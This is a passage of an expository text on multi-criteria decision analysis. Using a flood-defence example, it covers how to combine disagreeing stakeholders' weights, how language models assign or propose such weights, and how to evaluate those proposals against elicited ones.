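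The order of the attributes and the choice of a clearly superior option are more dependable than the exact ratios between weights. To improve the ratios, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than the calculation needs, so that people can resolve contradictions in their answers. Pöyhönen reports that greater awareness of the methodology reduced some biases in a small, preliminary experiment. In 1998, it was still unknown whether a skilled analyst could prevent these biases in a real decision. Reports of real decisions rarely mentioned biases, but Pöyhönen attributes this partly to analysts not checking for them.

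The precision the town needs depends on its options. For the three flood schemes, shifting the weight on homes by 0.02 is enough to change which one ranks first. In the apartment experiment, changing the reference attribute moved the average weight on the most important attribute by twice that.

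## What can be done when stakeholders disagree about the weights?

Asking better questions can remove some differences between two people's weights, but not those that exist because the people want different things. Suppose the residents near the river have weights of 0.70 for homes, 0.15 for cost and 0.15 for wetland, while the town's treasurer has 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Both sets are based on the original ranges and the same straight-line value functions.

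| Scheme | Value to residents | Value to treasurer | Average | Lower of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.441 | 0.699 | 0.570 | 0.441 | 0.239 |
| C | 0.563 | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.149 |
| B | 0.680 | 0.415 | 0.548 | 0.415 | 0.284 |

The residents rank the schemes B, C, A, and the treasurer ranks them A, C, B. Averaging their weights gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which puts A first. But C, which both rank second, has the highest minimum value and the smallest maximum regret.

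### Keeping the results separate

The analyst can report each stakeholder's ranking and leave the choice to the council. Bergup and colleagues did this for the Bochum campus, where none of the 691 energy systems was in the top tenth for all 11 stakeholders. However, every stakeholder's top tenth used the deep geothermal plant and the data centre's waste heat at full capacity, so the disagreement was mainly about heat pumps and biomass. People with similar rankings came from different institutional groups, so an average for "students" or "managers" could have hidden the real divisions.

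### Averaging the weights

When everyone has the same value functions, averaging people's weights gives the same result as averaging their overall values. If the value functions differ, the analyst has to combine those too. *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) shows that the group's value function for each attribute is then a weighted sum of the members' functions.

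An equal average gives the residents and the treasurer a weight of one half each. These are weights on people rather than on objectives. By examining his own preferences, the treasurer can work out how many homes a million euros is worth to him, but not how much those preferences should count compared with the residents'.

Each person's value runs from 0 to 1 only because the analyst scaled it that way. An analyst who uses equal weights therefore assumes that going from the worst possible scheme to the best matters as much to the treasurer as to the residents. People whose homes flood may have much more at stake. If the full improvement is worth more than about 1.19 times as much to the residents as to the treasurer, B has the highest total.

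The analyst's choice of ranges can also change the result. Suppose the analyst shortens the homes range to 400–900, the levels the three schemes reach, and adjusts everyone's weights to match. The residents' weights become 0.593, 0.203 and 0.203, and the treasurer's become 0.211, 0.507 and 0.282. Neither has changed their preferences, but the average now puts B ahead of A, 0.534 to 0.532. Shortening the range removes more of the residents' total value than of the treasurer's, so rescaling both totals to 1 gives the residents more influence.

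The geometric mean avoids this problem. With two people, the analyst multiplies their weights on each objective, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.503, 0.285 and 0.212, and A wins with either range for homes. The shorter range multiplies both people's weights on homes by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels out.

Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, recommend the geometric mean for combining different people's AHP comparisons. If one person considers homes four times as important as cost and another considers them a quarter as important, the geometric mean is 1, so the two objectives are equally important. The arithmetic mean is 2.125 whether the analyst compares homes with cost or cost with homes, so each objective would be about twice as important as the other.

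However, geometric averaging can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose one new scheme protects 80 more homes than another and costs 9 million euros less, but destroys 36 more hectares of wetland. The residents prefer the first scheme by 0.0025 and the treasurer prefers it by 0.0075, but the geometric weights put it behind by 0.013. Forman and Peniwati give an AHP example in which three people all prefer the same option, but two extreme answers make the other option win when the comparisons are combined.

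They accept this result when members give up their own preferences and act as one body. When members have different values, they recommend averaging the final scores of the options instead, which cannot overrule a unanimous preference. *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) similarly reports advice to combine comparisons only when experts have agreed on a common framework. The residents and the treasurer have different values, so the analyst should average their final scores. The geometric mean of those scores would favour C over A, by 0.556 to 0.555, but a geometric mean requires a meaningful zero, and the zero in the additive model is arbitrary.

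### Can one person's value be compared with another's?

Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure can combine people's rankings into a group ranking without violating some fairly reasonable conditions. Keeney, in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, replaced the rankings with numerical utilities and obtained a group utility function, but the function explicitly requires comparing utilities between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, while Amartya Sen argued that a planner judging social welfare may be justified in using them.

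The economist John Harsanyi defended these comparisons as something people make all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He argues that such comparisons are meaningful even though we will sometimes get them wrong, because we know little about other people's minds. He concedes that some may be impossible to make, such as how much pleasure others get from an obscure form of art.

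### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that society ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if two assumptions hold. The first is that each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility. The second, a Pareto condition, is that if everyone finds two gambles equally good, so does society. These assumptions don't guarantee positive weights, but Harsanyi later used a stronger Pareto condition that does: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also finds it better, society ranks it higher.

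Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. On a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, an apple is worth a to Ann and a strawberry is worth s to Bob. Compare two coin tosses:

- In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
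- In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good for society. Let x be the social utility of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, with two coconuts at 0 and two bananas at 1. The first toss is worth x/2. Let w be the social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v that of the reverse. The second toss is worth (wa + vs)/2, so

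x = wa + vs.

The constants w and v are weights on people. The proof shows that they exist but not how large they are, so it doesn't justify giving the residents and the treasurer one half each. *Foundations for group decision analysis* (2013) also derives a weighted sum and bases the weights on comparisons of utility and on each member's relative importance or power. These considerations can conflict, for example if the treasurer has power over the budget but personally gains little from any scheme.

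Sen's main objection is that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe choices between gambles and need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one with 10 and another with 0 have 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the equal outcome ranks higher under the theorem. Harsanyi's assumptions therefore allow a society to give priority to people who are worse off instead of maximizing total well-being.

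In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with a separate ranking of sure outcomes by the sum of individual utilities and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, instead questions whether well-being has a precise quantity of its own that utility could misrepresent.

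Sen's distinction also matters for the flood schemes. The values in the table measure how strongly people prefer one sure outcome to another, so Harsanyi's theorem supports adding them only if they also describe how the residents and the treasurer choose between gambles.

### Agreeing on a compromise

Stakeholders can also negotiate the weights. Oppla, an online platform with guidance on environmental decisions, notes that more interactive methods usually make participants more committed but require more resources. It also advises asking stakeholders to confirm any summary of their preferences. For Bochum, Bergup and colleagues suggested that the next step be a joint workshop where people could discuss the trade-offs behind their different rankings.

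Baucells and Sarin show that two people may need to agree on only one number. Suppose the residents and the treasurer settle on a weight of 0.55 for homes. This is five-eighths of the way from the treasurer's 0.30 to the residents' 0.70, so the residents' weights count for five-eighths of the group's and the treasurer's for three-eighths. Applying the same proportions to the other objectives gives weights of 0.2625 for cost and 0.1875 for wetland, and B ranks first. If they compromised differently on cost, the group could reject an option that both of them preferred.

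For a larger group of n stakeholders, n − 1 such agreements are enough if they connect everyone. If one unit of the treasurer's value counts the same as two of the residents', and one unit of a conservation group's counts the same as three of the treasurer's, then one unit of the conservation group's must count the same as six of the residents'.

Any agreed weight below about 0.517 selects A, and any higher weight selects B, so people may be choosing between the two options when they think they are only splitting the difference on homes. Baucells and Sarin therefore recommend checking more than one number and showing both people the resulting ranking, so they can reconsider if either has given up too much.

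### Choosing the option that does least badly

The council could instead choose the scheme with the highest minimum value, which is C. Its value stays between 0.550 and 0.563 however much weight the council gives each party, while A's could fall to 0.441 and B's to 0.415.

C never has the highest weighted sum of the two parties' values. A has the highest if the residents have less than about 54 per cent of the weight, and B does if they have more. Suppose the council drew lots, with a 52 per cent chance of B and a 48 per cent chance of A. The residents' expected value would be 0.565, compared with 0.563 under C, and the treasurer's would be 0.551, compared with 0.550. If these values describe their attitudes to risk, both would prefer the draw to C. A council that ranks C above both A and B must therefore give up either expected utility or the stronger Pareto condition.

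It might reasonably do so, because the draw would still leave one party with a scheme it strongly dislikes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers who accept the Pareto condition for sure outcomes but reject it for gambles.

Harsanyi points out that adding utilities requires units that are comparable between people, while protecting the worst-off person requires comparable levels. Suppose the residents are worse off than the treasurer by 0.2 at every score. Their values for A, C and B become 0.241, 0.363 and 0.480. The rule of protecting the worst-off person now selects B, because its lowest value, the treasurer's 0.415, is higher than the lowest value for A or C. A would still have the highest average, because all the averages would fall by the same amount. Minimizing the maximum regret would still select C, because regret depends only on the differences between each person's own values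 for the options.

### When a language model weights the people

A language model that scores a plan for several people at once also has to decide how much each person counts, and it may decide differently each time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues called this instability "weighting noise" in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (May 2026). They separated the model's task into estimation (judging how well the plan serves each person) and aggregation (combining those judgements into one score).

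In the flood example, suppose a model correctly estimates every value in the table but raises the residents' weight from 0.50 to 0.56 between two calls. A's total falls by 0.015 and B's rises by 0.016, so B overtakes A. C's total hardly changes, because the residents and the treasurer value it almost equally. In general, the change in score is

ΔR = (w₁ − w̄₁)u₁ + (w₂ − w̄₂)u₂ + … + (wₙ − w̄ₙ)uₙ,

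where uᵢ is person i's satisfaction, wᵢ is their weight in this call and w̄ᵢ is their average weight. The weights always sum to 1, so the changes cancel out if everyone is equally satisfied.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people. They made 55 versions of each plan that changed the wording, order or layout but kept the itinerary and its quality the same. Three language models then scored the plans from 1 to 10. One of them, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, so any difference in its scores for versions of the same plan came from the presentation. Changing the order in which one plan discussed the travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5.

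To measure the effect of the weights, the researchers had Gemini report a satisfaction score and a weight for each traveller. They then recalculated the totals from the same satisfaction scores, using fixed weights for each group. The table shows the variance of the totals across versions of the same plan, for medium- and high-quality plans.

| Weights on travellers | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people |
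|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model for each version | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Fixed by difficulty | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Fixing the weights clearly helped in groups of eight travellers but made little difference in smaller groups. Changes in the weights explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the total variance, so most of the instability had other causes, chiefly the satisfaction scores. Occasionally the weights mattered much more. In one group of five, the model gave extra weight to the two least satisfied travellers, which lowered the plan's score by 0.69 points.

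With eight travellers, the average change due to weights was 14 per cent of the standard deviation of the scores. That standard deviation measures variation between versions of the same plan, so the figure doesn't show how often unstable weights would put a worse plan ahead of a better one.

The DecompR method estimates each person's satisfaction separately and sets the weights before the model sees any plan. It gives more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet. On 650 new tasks, a travel-planning model trained with DecompR's scores as rewards achieved 7.07 for group utility and 49.8 for fairness, against 6.50 and 46.4 for a model trained on single overall scores. However, DecompR also changed how satisfaction was estimated, and the researchers did not train a model with separate estimates and equal weights, so the improvement may have little to do with the weights.

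Averaging many calls would reduce the noise, but the result would still reflect the model's average weights, which the stakeholders did not choose. A debate between language models playing the stakeholders would have the same problem if one model gave the final score.

Fixing the weights in advance makes the choice visible but doesn't make it fair. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a traveller with four firm requirements and two preferences gets a weight of 0.67, while one with only two preferences gets 0.09. If the town used this rule, stakeholders could gain influence by making more demands.

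## How can weights proposed by a language model be compared with elicited ones?

The flood stakeholder's answers gave weights of 0.50 for homes, 0.30 for cost and 0.20 for wetland. Suppose one language model proposes 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for these objectives, and another proposes 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Both proposals rank the objectives in the stakeholder's order, and they differ from each of the stakeholder's weights by the same amount in opposite directions. But scheme A ranks first under both the stakeholder's weights and the first proposal, while scheme B ranks first under the second. A researcher who measured only the distance between the weights would judge the two proposals equally good.

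### Putting both sets on the same footing

The person and the model have to weight the same attributes over the same ranges, and the researcher should score the options with the person's own value functions for both sets of weights. Otherwise a disagreement about the options can look like a disagreement about weights. This could have happened when Pan and colleagues replaced evaluators' own scores with the average of other people's. Using one other person's scores made the results about as much worse as using an average, so averaging was not the cause.

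Models often give importance scores instead of weights. Boresta and colleagues asked theirs to rate each criterion from 1 to 9, averaged the repeated ratings for each criterion, and divided each average by the sum of the averages. They then applied these weights to patients' total waiting time divided by 120 minutes, and to doctors' idle time and overtime divided by 60 minutes. If they had divided waiting time by 60 as well, the same weight would have made each minute of waiting count twice as much. They note that these divisors are part of the conversion from scores to weights.

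In the flood example, suppose a model rates homes 8, cost 6 and wetland 4, which gives weights of 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. If the cost score was based on a range of 40 million euros, the town's range of 20 million is half as wide. With a straight-line value function, the cost score should therefore fall to 3, and the weights become 0.533, 0.200 and 0.267. This conversion moves B from last place to first. But the range a model reports may not reflect how it produced the score. It is safer to describe the three swings to the model and ask for ratings, as an interviewer would. The researcher can then cap the budget at 20 million euros in a second prompt and check that the cost rating halves.

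The researcher also needs to record each model's version and settings and exactly what it was told, including the person's own words and any personal details. Boresta and colleagues included a prompt with only the role and the criteria, so they could see how the description of the clinic changed the answers. A study of individual weights needs a similar prompt with no information about the person, and another with a statement by someone else. If the other person's statement produces equally accurate weights, the model has not extracted anything useful about this person from their own statement.

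A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one answer isn't enough. Boresta and colleagues collected 20 answers for every combination of role, clinic description and condition. Averaging them gives a steadier estimate but can hide errors. A model that alternated between the two proposals above would average exactly 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, even though half its answers would put B first. The researcher should score each answer separately as well as the average, because a user will usually see only one answer.

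The order of the objectives in the prompt should also vary. If the researcher infers the model's weights from its choices, every pair of options has to appear in both orders. Boresta and colleagues did this with emergency department plans that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. They modelled the probability of choosing the plan with the shorter wait as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(aΔw − bΔc + gz))).

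Here Δw is that plan's advantage in waiting time and Δc is its extra opening hours, both rescaled to the ranges in use. The variable z is 1 if the plan comes first and −1 if it comes second, so g measures the effect of position. The weight on waiting is a/(a + b). Repeating some questions with the plans in the same order shows how often the model gives a different answer to an identical question.

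### Measuring the difference

The table adds a third proposal, which gives homes the right weight but gives cost too much and wetland too little.

| Proposed weights (homes, cost, wetland) | Total absolute difference | Log-ratio distance | Scheme ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.340 | A |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.349 | B |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.713 | A |

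The total absolute difference is the sum of the gaps between the proposed and elicited weights, ignoring their signs. A change from 0.20 to 0.10 adds as much to the total as a change from 0.60 to 0.50, although the first halves the objective's weight. Under the third proposal, the stakeholder would give up 4 homes instead of 8 to save a hectare of wetland.

Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, argue that only the ratios between weights carry information. Because weights sum to 1, one can't rise unless another falls, which also makes ordinary statistical tests on separate weights misleading. They recommend distances based on the logarithms of the ratios. For two sets of weights w and u on n attributes, the log-ratio distance, also called the Aitchison distance, is

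d(w, u) = √[(1/n) Σ (ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) − ln(uᵢ/uⱼ))²],

where the sum covers every pair of attributes once. *Compositional Synthetic Controls* (2026) illustrates the difference with the shares of services, industry and agriculture in three regions' economies. Two of the regions are equally far from the third by ordinary straight-line distance. But services are 5.5 times as large as industry in the third region, 2.9 times in one of the others and 18.5 times in the other.

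Log-ratio distance exaggerates differences between very small weights. Changing a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 halves its ratio to every other weight but can hardly affect a decision. The distance is also undefined when a weight is zero, as *A Jensen-Shannon divergence based k-NN algorithm for missing value imputation* (2026) notes. Some people do give zeros, such as the stakeholder in Bochum who gave no weight to energy diversity. Replacing a zero with a small number makes the result depend on that number. If a model proposed 0.60, 0.40 and 0 for the flood stakeholder, the distance would be 2.6 with 0.01 in place of the zero and 4.5 with 0.001.

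Rank correlation compares only the order of the objectives. All three proposals get a perfect score, and with three objectives even a random order is right one time in six. The measure is more informative with ten objectives, but it still can't show how much more one objective matters than another.

Averaging over people can also hide a model's failure to tell them apart. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) studies language models that answer as particular people, and it reports two correlations between the models' answers and the people's. The first is calculated across one person's answers to many questions, and the second across many people's answers to one question. If most residents care more about homes than wetland, a model that gives everyone the same weights will do well on the first measure, even though it can't distinguish one resident from another. The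 paper also plots the model's error against the person's answer. For a model that gives everyone the same weight on homes, the slope would be −1, because its error falls by 0.10 for every 0.10 rise in the person's weight.

### Predicting choices

Weights should also predict what a person chooses. To test this, the researcher asks the person to make choices that weren't used to produce either set of weights (held-out choices) and counts how many each set predicts correctly. The result depends heavily on which pairs of schemes the researcher offers. If one scheme in a pair is better on every objective, any positive weights will predict the choice.

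High accuracy can also come from something other than the weights. Boresta and colleagues' formula predicted 85.5 to 90.3 per cent of a small model's held-out choices, but so did a rule that always predicted the option listed first. They therefore also used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability that an option is chosen and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is chosen and 0 if not. If a person chooses the predicted option nine times out of ten, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.09 and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.18, although both have the same accuracy. Weights alone don't give a probability, so the researcher must first estimate from other choices how consistently the person chooses.

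### Decision loss

Agreement on the best option is the share of decisions in which both sets of weights rank the same option first. It doesn't measure how much worse a wrong choice is. The flood stakeholder's best option is A, and choosing C instead would be a smaller loss than choosing B, but both count as failures.

Decision loss measures that cost. If V is overall value under the elicited weights, x is the best option under those weights, and y is the best option under the proposed weights, then

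decision loss = V(x) − V(y).

The first and third proposals have no loss because A still ranks first. The second ranks B first, so its loss is 0.570 − 0.5475 = 0.0225. At the stakeholder's exchange rates, this is worth 1.5 million euros or 36 protected homes. The loss is small because the schemes are close in value, but B is the stakeholder's last choice, and picking a scheme at random would lose only 0.012 on average.

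The loss can't be larger than the total absolute difference between the two sets of weights. Since y scores at least as well as x under the proposed weights, any lead x has under the elicited weights must come from the differences between the two sets. Each of these differences is multiplied by a difference in scores, which is never more than 1. The loss therefore can't exceed 0.20 for any of the three proposals, whatever the options. Log-ratio distance gives no such simple limit on the loss.

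*Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) expresses the value of the chosen option as a share of the best possible value. For the second proposal, that share is 96 per cent. If the town had set the ranges from the three schemes themselves, the zero point would have moved and the share would be 93 per cent. Converting the loss into euros or homes avoids this dependence on the ranges, although the figure in euros becomes very large for someone who gives cost almost no weight.

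McClelland also shows why correlation between overall values is a poor substitute. In one example, a person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 chooses from many options whose two scores lie on a quarter-circle, so improving one score always worsens the other. Equal weights explain only 12.4 per cent of the variance in this person's evaluations, but the option that ranks highest under them has 90 per cent of the maximum value by the person's own weights. If the weights are reversed, the top option has only 60 per cent. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, defends correlation because most social choices involve picking the better candidates from a list. This argument applies better to a university admitting dozens of students than to a town building one flood scheme.

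### Baselines

Weights proposed by a language model are useful only if they are better than weights the town could get more easily. In the flood example, simple formulas give weights that are hard to improve on.

| Baseline | Weights | Total absolute difference | Log-ratio distance | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.566 | 0.0225 |
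| Fixed ratio of 0.716 | 0.449, 0.321, 0.230 | 0.103 | 0.181 | 0 |

Equal weights can be set without asking stakeholders any questions, and Dawes found that they predicted outcomes surprisingly well. In one study, 80 students tried to predict the grades of 90 others from ten pieces of information, such as test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum reached 0.60. Equal weights do well when people have chosen relevant variables, put them on a common scale, and know that higher values of each go with better outcomes. The variables also must not be negatively correlated with one another.

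McClelland argues that real decisions usually don't meet the last condition. Once the analyst removes options that are worse on everything, a gain on one attribute tends to mean a loss on another. Across the three flood schemes, the scores for homes have a correlation below −0.99 with the scores for both cost and wetland. Equal weights happen to select the right scheme for this stakeholder, but for the residents in the previous example, who gave homes a weight of 0.70, equal weights would select A and lose 0.239.

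Dawes and McClelland draw different lessons from the same case. In the 1970s, Denver's policymakers could not agree how to weigh a police bullet's power to stop an attacker against the injuries it caused, so two researchers weighted the objectives equally. Dawes reports that they found a bullet that was better than the old one on both counts, and the city adopted it. McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever the weights. The improvement on the old bullet doesn't show that equal weights were right, because if stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, the bullet chosen with equal weights had only 65 per cent of the value of the best one available.

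Rank-based formulas need only the order of the swings. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* reports that the centroid formula was better than two others at finding the best option. But *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas against a large sample of real elicited weights, and the centroid did relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on average. A simpler rule, which makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it, did as well on three of the four measures. These two rules may fit people's actual priorities better, or they may reproduce elicitation's tendency to make weights too even.

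In the simulations reported in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, rankings and ratios both performed substantially better than equal weights. A model that has read a page about someone's priorities should therefore have to beat a formula based on that person's ranking. In the flood example, the fixed-ratio rule comes closer to the elicited weights than any of the three proposals.

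Another baseline for a person's weights is the average of everyone else's. A model that has learned only what people generally want may match this average but will not beat it. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the geometric mean, which is the best single guess if the researcher measures errors by squared log-ratio distance. The ordinary mean is best for squared differences between the weights.

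The weights have to be compared person by person. A model that assigned both the residents and the treasurer the average of their weights would match the group's average exactly but still choose the residents' least favourite scheme for them.

### How closely should a model agree?

People's own weights change when they answer again, so a model's weights can't be expected to match them perfectly. A retest measures how much the same person's answers change, and the model's disagreement with that person can be compared with this amount. The data behind *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* allow such a comparison because 2,058 Americans repeated 17 experimental tasks in a later survey. The tasks concerned biases and prices, not weights, but a study of weights could use the same design.

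A model's weights can agree with a person's interview more closely than the person's own retest does. Suppose each interview gives the person's settled weights plus an independent random error. The difference between two interviews then includes two errors, while the difference between an interview and the settled weights includes only one. If two interviews typically differ by 0.10, a model that gave the settled weights exactly would typically differ from an interview by about 0.07, which is 0.10 divided by the square root of 2. For correlations, the ceiling is the square root of the retest correlation, so a model could reach 0.90 if the retest correlation is 0.81.

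A model whose weights differ from those of the first interview by 0.10 therefore matches them as well as a second interview does. If the difference is regularly much less than 0.07, the researcher should check whether the person's answers leaked into the prompt. When people remember their earlier ratings, the retest overstates their consistency and sets too high a standard for the model.

### When the elicited weights may be wrong

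A model's weights can differ from the elicited ones and still be closer to what the person wants. The nuclear waste experiment in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* gave reason to doubt swing weights. A researcher can allow for errors in the elicited weights by calculating the decision loss under every plausible set of weights, as McClelland suggests.

For the flood stakeholder, suppose any weight on homes from 0.46 to 0.54 is equally likely, with cost and wetland keeping their ratio of 3 to 2. Choosing B loses up to 0.074, but loses nothing if the true weight is above 0.517. On average, B loses 0.027 and A loses 0.004. A is still the better choice, although B may not be a mistake.

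A second elicitation method helps to estimate how much error each set of weights contains. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.010 between swing weights and trade-off weights, 0.016 between swing weights and the model's, and 0.014 between trade-off weights and the model's. If the three sets have independent errors, each distance is the sum of two error variances. Solving the three equations gives error variances of 0.006 for swing weighting, 0.004 for trade-off questions and 0.010 for the model. But two methods used with the same person can share a bias, which would make them look more accurate than they are and the model look less accurate than it is.

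Both sets of weights can be tested on how well they predict the person's later choices. This requires no ratings, but people may give the most important attribute too much weight when they choose. The person can also judge the two sets of weights directly. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used similar checks in *From Weights to Words*, in experiments where 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Their method infers preferences from choices and describes them in words. They tested the inferences on held-out choices and asked participants to compare two descriptions of their preferences.

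These tests can give conflicting results. People consistently endorsed the results more when they could edit the inferences, but Wojtowicz and colleagues say only that editing can improve prediction. People may like a description because it flatters them or because they helped to write it. In the flood study, the researcher should therefore show each set of weights with the exchange rates and the ranking of schemes it implies, but without revealing its source.

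### Showing the proposal first

Some tools start with weights proposed by a language model. In *CritLens* (2026), which helps people choose products from reviews, the model lists criteria and compares them in pairs on Saaty's scale, and the user then reviews the result. This saves the user work, but weights that a person has accepted or adjusted this way can't serve as an independent benchmark for the same model.

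Suppose the flood stakeholder sees the model's proposed weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 before the interview and shifts their own weights halfway towards them, to 0.55, 0.275 and 0.175. The total absolute difference falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the decision loss appears to be zero because B now ranks first under both sets, even though the model's proposal is no closer to what the stakeholder originally wanted.

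Dawes describes a similar problem in studies of couples. A simple score, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments, correlated 0.40 with marital happiness in Oregon and 0.81 in Texas. Dawes suggests the Texas figure may be higher because couples there rated their happiness after recording how often they made love and argued. One participant decided to divorce after seeing the record.

Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people the inferences only after each choice, so the inferences couldn't influence that choice but could influence later ones. A benchmark interview should end before the person sees any proposed weights, and the interviewer shouldn't know them either. To measure how seeing a proposal affects people's answers, the researcher can randomly assign some people to see one before the interview. If their elicited weights are closer to the model's than other people's are, the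 proposal may have anchored them or reminded them of something they cared about. The researcher can separate these explanations by randomly raising or lowering the weights people see. A random change contains no information about what people want, so if their elicited weights shift with it, that indicates anchoring.

### A study of flood preferences

A town could run the full comparison with 350 residents. Each resident would write a short statement about what they want from a flood scheme before seeing any weights or rating any swings. The researchers would give the model each statement, together with the attributes and their ranges, but not the three schemes.

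The main group would have 250 people, to allow for a fifth dropping out. In the first interview, they would give their value functions and answer both swing and trade-off questions, in random order. Four weeks later, they would choose between 24 pairs of schemes and then repeat the swing weighting. In ten pairs, their first swing weights and the model's average proposal would predict opposite choices. Another ten would be random pairs of realistic schemes, and in the last four, one scheme would be better on every objective. The researchers would report results for the three kinds of pair separately. People would see both sets of weights only at the end, unlabelled and in random order, and say which fits them better.

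The other 100 people would see a proposal before their only interview. The researchers would raise the model's weight on homes by 0.10 for half of them and lower it by 0.10 for the rest, adjust the other weights to match, and tell participants about the changes afterwards. If people moved halfway towards the weights they saw, the two halves' average weights on homes would differ by 0.10. With a standard deviation of 0.15 between people, the study would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

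For each person in the main group, the model would answer 20 times with the person's own statement and 20 times with a randomly chosen stranger's, with the objectives listed in reverse order half the time. It would also answer 20 times with no statement. The main measure would be the average decision loss, calculated using the swing weights from the second interview as the standard, over 1,000 simulated sets of five schemes. No scheme in a set would be better than another on every objective. The researchers would score the weights from the first interview, the model's individual answers and the baselines in the same way. The secondary measures would be absolute difference, log-ratio distance and accuracy on held-out choices.

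The researchers would calculate the difference in loss for each person and then average over people. To estimate the uncertainty, they would repeatedly resample people, keeping each person's answers together, as Boresta and colleagues kept both orders of a pair together. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, a study of 200 people would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.01. For the flood stakeholder, 0.01 is equivalent to 16 homes. Both standard deviations are assumptions that a pilot should check.

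Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish the plan and say how they will interpret each result.

| Result for the model's proposals | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Lower loss than with a stranger's statement | The model used what the person wrote |
| Lower loss than the average of other residents' weights | It did better than describing a typical resident |
| Lower loss than fixed-ratio weights from the person's ranking | The statement gave it more than a ranking would |
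| Loss at most 0.01 above the first interview's, allowing for uncertainty | It predicted the second interview about as well as the first interview did |

With the held-out choices and the final verdict, the researchers don't have to assume that the interview is correct. If the model's weights correctly predict most of the ten disputed choices, and people also prefer them to their own swing weights, the researchers should re-examine the interview before attributing the disagreement to errors in the model's weights.

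## How do language models turn a user's own words into weights?

The quickest way to get weights from a language model is to give it a person's description of what they want and ask for numbers. More complex systems interview the person first, or use the description to make a rough estimate of the weights and then correct it with the person's choices. All of these methods require input from the person whose weights they produce, unlike methods that give the model only a role or a demographic profile.

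### From a description to weights

Jovine and colleagues built LISTEN-U, a method for picking one option from a list too long for anyone to read. The user writes a paragraph about their priorities. The program puts this paragraph in a prompt with a role for the model to play (such as a university registrar), a definition of each attribute, and an instruction to return a weight for each numerical attribute. The program then rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1 across the available options and finds the option with the highest weighted sum.

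In the next round, the program shows the model its previous weights and a full description of the winning option, in the original units. The model criticizes the option in light of the user's paragraph and proposes new weights, which may change the winning option. The experiments ran for up to 25 rounds. The user takes no part after writing the paragraph.

Suppose the flood stakeholder writes that the town should protect as many homes as it can without overspending or ruining the wetland. The model might start with weights of 0.60 for homes, 0.25 for cost and 0.15 for wetland, which rank scheme B first. Given that B costs 26 million euros and destroys 30 hectares, it might then revise the weights to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which rank A first. But A protects only 400 homes, so the model could return to the earlier weights in the next round. If it kept alternating, the result would depend on when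 the program stopped.

The prompts that Jovine and colleagues publish define the attributes but don't give their ranges. The model's first weights are therefore importance ratings, with the same fault as SMART's. The model has no information on whether the prices on the list differ by 10 dollars or by 1,000. Later rounds give the model the levels of one option, but still not the ranges.

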